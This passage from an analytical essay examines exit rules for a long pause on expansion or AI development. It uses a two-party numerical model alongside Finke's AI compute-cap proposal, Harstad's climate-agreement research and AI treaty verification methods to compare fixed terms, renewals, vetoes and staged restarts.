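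Ord partly answers this by saying that he never proposed a ban on all new technology. In *The Precipice* he also prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules to a world with a single centre of power. Another defender of the long reflection would allow many changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that which changes count as irreversible depends on how much effort and coordination one allows for reversing them, and that with enough of both, perhaps only extinction does.

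Other defenders admit that the reflection might become permanent but prefer that to extinction, or to a future in which competition gradually destroys everything people now value. Hanson would rather have an unrestricted economy of emulated human minds than an eternal reflection. An exit rule can't settle this disagreement, which is about what makes a future good.

A designer can still limit the veto through the penalty for leaving. If the penalty is 10 points, Alta can't hold Bora in the pause forever, because Bora will leave once it has nothing more to gain from reflection. The pause could become permanent if the penalty exceeded the value of the stars. Enforcement therefore needs to be strong enough to deter an early breach, but not so strong that one party can block the restart indefinitely. In the example, many penalties meet both conditions. A penalty of 12 points removes Alta's reason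 to break the pause if Bora gives the most it would be willing to give for Alta's consent, and a penalty of 16 does so if they split the difference. Bora could bear either penalty, since it has 80 points to gain.

This would not help if people in Bora no longer wanted to leave, which is the possibility Hanson raises in his argument about habit. The whaling moratorium gives that argument some support. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complains that the world has come to treat a temporary catch limit of zero as a ban. But some of the governments that voted for the moratorium may have wanted a permanent ban from the beginning, in which case habit would explain little of their support for one now.

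## Combining exit rules and restarting in stages

A designer doesn't have to pick a fixed date, an open end or a veto and leave it at that. Most agreements mix them, and there are at least six separate choices to make:

- how long each term lasts;
- whether the pause lapses or continues if nobody acts at the end of a term;
- who may extend or end it, and by what majority;
- how much notice a party must give before it leaves;
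- how far the parties may prepare for the restart while the pause still holds;
- which obligations, such as inspections or a guaranteed share, continue after the restart.

The default when nobody acts can matter as much as the length of the term. The European Union froze the assets of Russia's central bank in 2022, and the freeze initially lapsed every six months unless all 27 member states renewed it. Any one of them could have released the money by refusing. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger 2025) describes how the member states changed this in December 2025 by using an emergency article that no single state can block. The freeze now continues until a qualified majority votes to end it. Hungary protested that the step was unlawful, and four other governments reportedly said it should not set a precedent. If Alta is relying on its right to refuse a renewal, it needs to know whether the other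 parties could remove that right by another procedure.

### Finke's criteria and proposal

Finke considers an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. The cap would rise in steps as the parties met agreed conditions, and a large enough rise would amount to ending the agreement. Finke ranks four criteria for judging possible conditions, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Accuracy comes first, meaning that a condition tracks the real danger even if someone is trying to manipulate it. Sovereignty comes second, meaning that states keep a plausible way out. Verifiability is third and successful precedent is fourth.

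| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
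| A condition that the parties specify later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

None of the criteria directly measures how tempting it would be to break the agreement early. Sovereignty comes closest, because Finke expects states that feel trapped to be more likely to cheat. Some conditions also let one side delay the restart. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause a few incidents, and a state that the global project needed as a member could refuse to join.

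A fixed time limit gets a low grade for accuracy partly because developers could prepare for the expiry. The parties might then have to limit preparation too, which would make enforcement harder. Lobbyists could also organise around the date.

Finke still recommends a fixed term, but uses it to allow time for writing a better condition. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed its members to research and led to binding limits two years later. Finke would impose limits from the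 start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

Alta's slow decline would cause little trouble under this proposal, because Alta would lose 4 points by waiting five years, after counting the benefits of reflection, but 10 by breaking the agreement. A faster shift in power could defeat the proposal. In Alexander's example of unequal growth driven by AI, the slower country's share falls by about 5 points a year. With the same penalty, that country would gain by breaking a five-year agreement while more than about two years remained. This is a pessimistic case, because a cap on training would probably slow such growth.

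The withdrawal clause weakens the proposal further. If Alta lost only 4 points by leaving lawfully, the longest pause it would complete would fall to five years, so a five-year term with no extension would be just short enough. If everyone expected the two-year extension, Alta would gain by leaving at any time in the first two years.

The proposal does less to weaken the head-start motive. Even with four months' notice, a party that had already prepared could have an eight-month lead. In an industry that doubles every year, that lead is worth about 11 points, more than the penalty for an open breach. A race could also begin after five years if the parties had agreed on nothing, and everyone would know the date in advance.

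### Ten-year terms

Suppose Alta and Bora replace their thirty-year pause with a ten-year one that lapses unless both renew it. Alta reaches year ten with a share of 40 points plus 2 gained from reflection, for a total of 42. Breaking the pause on the first day would have given Alta 40, and breaking it later would have given it less. Alta therefore has no reason to break the pause, even though its share is falling as fast as before.

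In year ten, however, Alta can refuse to renew without penalty. Another ten years would earn it 2 points from reflection but reduce its share by 10 points, so it refuses. Because the term is short, the pause lapses lawfully instead of ending in a breach. The two parties end up with 104 points between them, compared with 90 after a breach on the first day and 112 after a completed thirty-year pause.

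Bora could pay Alta to renew the pause. Another ten years would gain Bora 12 points and lose Alta 8, so any payment between 8 and 12 points would leave both better off. Bora would have to pay at least 16 points for two renewals, but only 14 to keep Alta in a fixed thirty-year pause, because Alta would face a penalty for leaving. Renewals do let Bora pay in instalments, each of which has to make up for only ten years of decline. This is close to the gradual adjustment that keeps the peace in Powell's theory, provided that Bora has something to give that Alta can keep.

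The longest term that Alta will sit through is

(cost of breaking − value of a head start) ÷ (yearly loss − yearly benefit)

The limit on the term is 12.5 years without a head start and five years with a head start worth 6 points. A ten-year term leaves room for a head start of only 2 points. A decline of 6 points a year reduces the limit to 1.7 years even without a head start. So a ten-year term protects against slow declines, and against fast ones that the parties foresee before they renew. But if Alta renewed in year 20 and learned a year later that it would lose 30 points between years 25 and 30, it would gain 19 points by breaking the pause in year 25, just as it would under the fixed term.

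Whether short terms work also depends on what the parties expect at renewal. Two powers that stay evenly matched both gain from renewing, so neither has a reason to move first while both expect the pause to continue. If they expect it to lapse and a head start is worth 12 points, each gains by moving first at any time in the ten years. A credible rumour that one side will refuse to renew could start a race.

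The benefit to Alta disappears if other parties can renew the pause over its objection. It then has to plan for all thirty years, and it gains 14 points by breaking the pause on the first day.

A refusal need not end cooperation. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, model countries that can reopen a pollution agreement in any period. Members abandon a weak agreement at the first opportunity, and several short-lived agreements can come before one that lasts. A good agreement survives only if its members are not too confident of quickly getting another one, since each would like to stay outside the next agreement while the others cut pollution. Countries can resume cutting pollution after a gap of a few years, and Alta and Bora could likewise resume their pause, but they could not recall the ships that had left in the meantime.

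### How behaviour changes before a renegotiation

Economists have studied a related problem in climate agreements, where governments negotiate limits on emissions but each decides for itself how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has already invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to accept a tighter limit. Countries that expect this invest less. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) found that investment is too low when an agreement is short or close to its end. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that a series of short agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement at all. In the 2024 paper, Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report that governments seeking concessions in climate talks pointed to the advantage of countries such as Denmark, which already relied more on renewable energy.

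In a pause, the matching investments are those that make waiting easier, such as better inspection technology or industries that need nothing from space. A party that could wait comfortably might face demands to accept stricter limits at the next renewal, so it would have a reason to put off such investments until the talks were over. That delay would make everyone less patient just when the pause came up for renewal.

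Harstad offers two remedies. Limits can tighten towards the end of a term, so that countries still need the technology, or the old limits can stay in force while the parties negotiate new ones. In the second case, a country that has not invested finds the old limits painful and bargains from a weak position, which it can avoid by investing beforehand. *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad, 2010) points out that governments following this plan would seem unable to keep their word, because they would repeatedly promise strict limits and then relax them, but in the model this produces the best possible outcome.

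Alta wants the old terms to lapse, because if the pause continues by default, it can't leave without a penalty and its share keeps falling. Harstad's countries are identical and all benefit from restraint in every period, so none of them is in Alta's position. A pause that continues by default therefore suits parties that expect to stay about equal, while a party that expects to decline will want the pause to lapse or its share to be protected separately.

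In the models, a longer term delays the fall in investment but makes it harder for the parties to respond to new information. Harstad finds that the best term is longer when technology lasts longer and shorter when the future harm from emissions is more uncertain.

How long parties commit also depends on who has joined. In Battaglini and Harstad's *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2012), only large coalitions commit to long terms. If a country expected to join stays out, the others may prefer a short agreement, hoping it will join next time. They then invest less in technology, which hurts the absent country too, so fewer countries want to stay out. In a standard model without this effect, at most three countries join. Eichner and Kollenbach reply that countries cut back only on technology that takes a long time to build. If a quick alternative is cheap enough, the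 effect disappears and the large coalition no longer forms.

The founders could similarly offer a long pause if every major power joined and a short one if any stayed out. This threat would be riskier than in climate policy, because a short pause would also bring a possible race closer for the founders.

### Limits on preparation

Short terms and short notice periods favour whoever has prepared most, so they work better if the agreement also limits preparation. The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms and more efficient chips, as well as large training runs. Efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (leading AI chips worth about $30,000 each in 2025) outside monitored sites.

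Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips. This would lengthen the *breakout time*, the time a cheater needs to build a superintelligence, because the cheater would first have to learn to make chips. They decided against it because they think inspectors can track the chips while the world keeps using them.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much such limits could prolong cooperation. Cooperation would last until month 18.9 if computing power doubled every six months, but only until month 10.9 if it doubled every three.

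For Alta and Bora, a cap on shipyards would also shorten the lead that either could gain by launching early. But an equal ban on new shipyards would preserve any lead Bora already had when the ban began. Requiring a year of visible work before every launch would treat them more evenly, if inspectors could be sure of seeing the work.

### Raising the limit in stages

The parties could also open the contested star systems in stages, for example a quarter to everyone at each of four dates. A head start that was worth 12 points when all 100 were available would then be worth 3 at each stage, much less than the 10 points a party loses by breaching. This is also true at the last stage, so cooperation can't unravel from a final round in which breaching is tempting.

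A party might still ignore the stages and claim everything it could reach, so inspectors have to discover a breach before it goes far beyond the current limit. The penalty also has to stay large as fewer stars remain unclaimed. If the other side could punish a breach only by withholding later cooperation, worth perhaps a tenth of the stars still unclaimed, the penalty at the last stage would be 2.5 points, and a party would again gain by moving first.

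Restarting in stages does not remove Alta's preventive motive, because Alta can foresee its share at every stage. It can also make an early breach more likely. If the stages come in years 30, 35, 40 and 45, Alta gets 20% of the first quarter, 15% of the second, 10% of the third and 5% of the fourth, or 12.5 points in all. A single restart in year 30 would give it 20. Even if Alta collected the full benefit of reflection until year 45 under the staged restart, it would gain 18.5 points by breaking the pause on the first day, compared with 14 under the single restart.

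Stages in years 15, 20, 25 and 30 would give Alta 27.5 points and reduce its gain from breaking on the first day to 6.5. Alta does better because the parties divide more of the stars before its position has weakened much. But they would settle a quarter of the stars halfway through the period they had set aside for deciding whether to settle any.

Equal quotas at each stage would help Alta more, if Bora kept to them. Stages make Bora's promise to do so somewhat easier to believe, because Alta would already hold its earlier quotas if Bora broke its word later, though Bora might still be strong enough to take those quotas by force.

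### The rules under the same numbers

In the next table, as in the example, Alta loses 1 point a year, the yearly benefit is 0.2 and the penalty is 10. The last column shows the case where two parties stay level with each other and a head start would be worth 12 points if all the stars were open.

| Exit rule | Alta's total if it waits | Alta's gain from breaking on the first day | When Alta gains by breaking | When level parties gain by moving first |
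|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date in year 30 | 26 | 14 | First 17.5 years | Last 10 years |
| Open-ended, 30 years expected | 31.5 | 8.5 | About the first 27 years | Never, if the chance of ending stays constant |
| Veto, Bora pays 10 points in year 30 | 36 | 4 | First 5 years | Once they expect a restart within 10 years |
| Ten-year term, lapses unless both renew | 42 | −2 | Never | Throughout, if they expect a lapse |
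| Ten-year terms that others renew until year 30 | 26 | 14 | First 17.5 years | Last 10 years |
| Five-year term, no extension | 46 | −6 | Never | Throughout, if they expect a lapse |
| Four stages, years 15 to 30 | 33.5 | 6.5 | First 8 years | Never, if each limit holds |
| Four stages, years 30 to 45 | 21.5 | 18.5 | First 23 years | Never, if each limit holds |
| Fixed date in year 30, Alta guaranteed 34 points | 40 | 0 | Never | Last 10 years |

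The short terms do well in the middle columns because Alta leaves lawfully, after only five or ten years of reflection. The guarantee in the last row keeps Alta in the pause for all thirty years, but Bora has to honour the guarantee when Bora is strong enough to take back 14 of those 34 points.

### Judging a proposal

Someone assessing a real proposal could work through these steps:

1. Estimate what share each party expects at several possible restart dates. Use the forecasts of its own planners where possible, since they will make the decision.
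2. Calculate the longest term that the fastest-declining party would sit through, and repeat the calculation for the worst decline that anyone considers plausible.
3. Find out what happens if the parties agree on nothing by the last day. Whoever prefers that outcome can get it by refusing everything else.
4. List what each party may lawfully build before the restart, and convert it into months of lead.
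5. Compare the time inspectors need with the response window at the end of the term, when it may be much shorter than at the beginning.
6. Check which penalties, inspections and guarantees will still apply the day after the restart.
7. Do all of this again before each renewal.

The fifth step requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. In Gan's example, inspection that is just good enough to deter a rational government would still miss 68% of secret programmes until it was too late. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much inspection, which would cost more than three times what either country would be willing to pay.

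Inspectors can also look for signs that a party is preparing to break out. For AI, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest tracking spending, especially on chips, raw materials and other parts for data centres. They would also track the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills to contribute to a secret project. Scher and colleagues would monitor where former AI researchers work and place auditors in organisations that used to do such research. A centre founded in 1994 did something similar for Soviet nuclear scientists by keeping them in peaceful jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records, infrared satellite images, and unexplained economic or military gains. Inspectors using these methods would struggle to find a data centre under the sea or a project spread over many small sites.

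Political behaviour can also be a sign. Khartoum refused to let the peacekeepers stay past the end date, and Moscow spent many months preparing its test sites before resuming testing. In a long reflection, a party might stop spending on things that make waiting easier, or move its best engineers to work it won't describe.

Most of these signs become harder to interpret as the restart approaches, because a party that intends to wait will also be training crews and ordering fuel. The agreement can make them clearer by stating which preparations the parties may make and how long before the restart they may begin each one. Accepting a fuel delivery two years ahead of that schedule would then be a breach in itself, and the other side could respond before any ship left.
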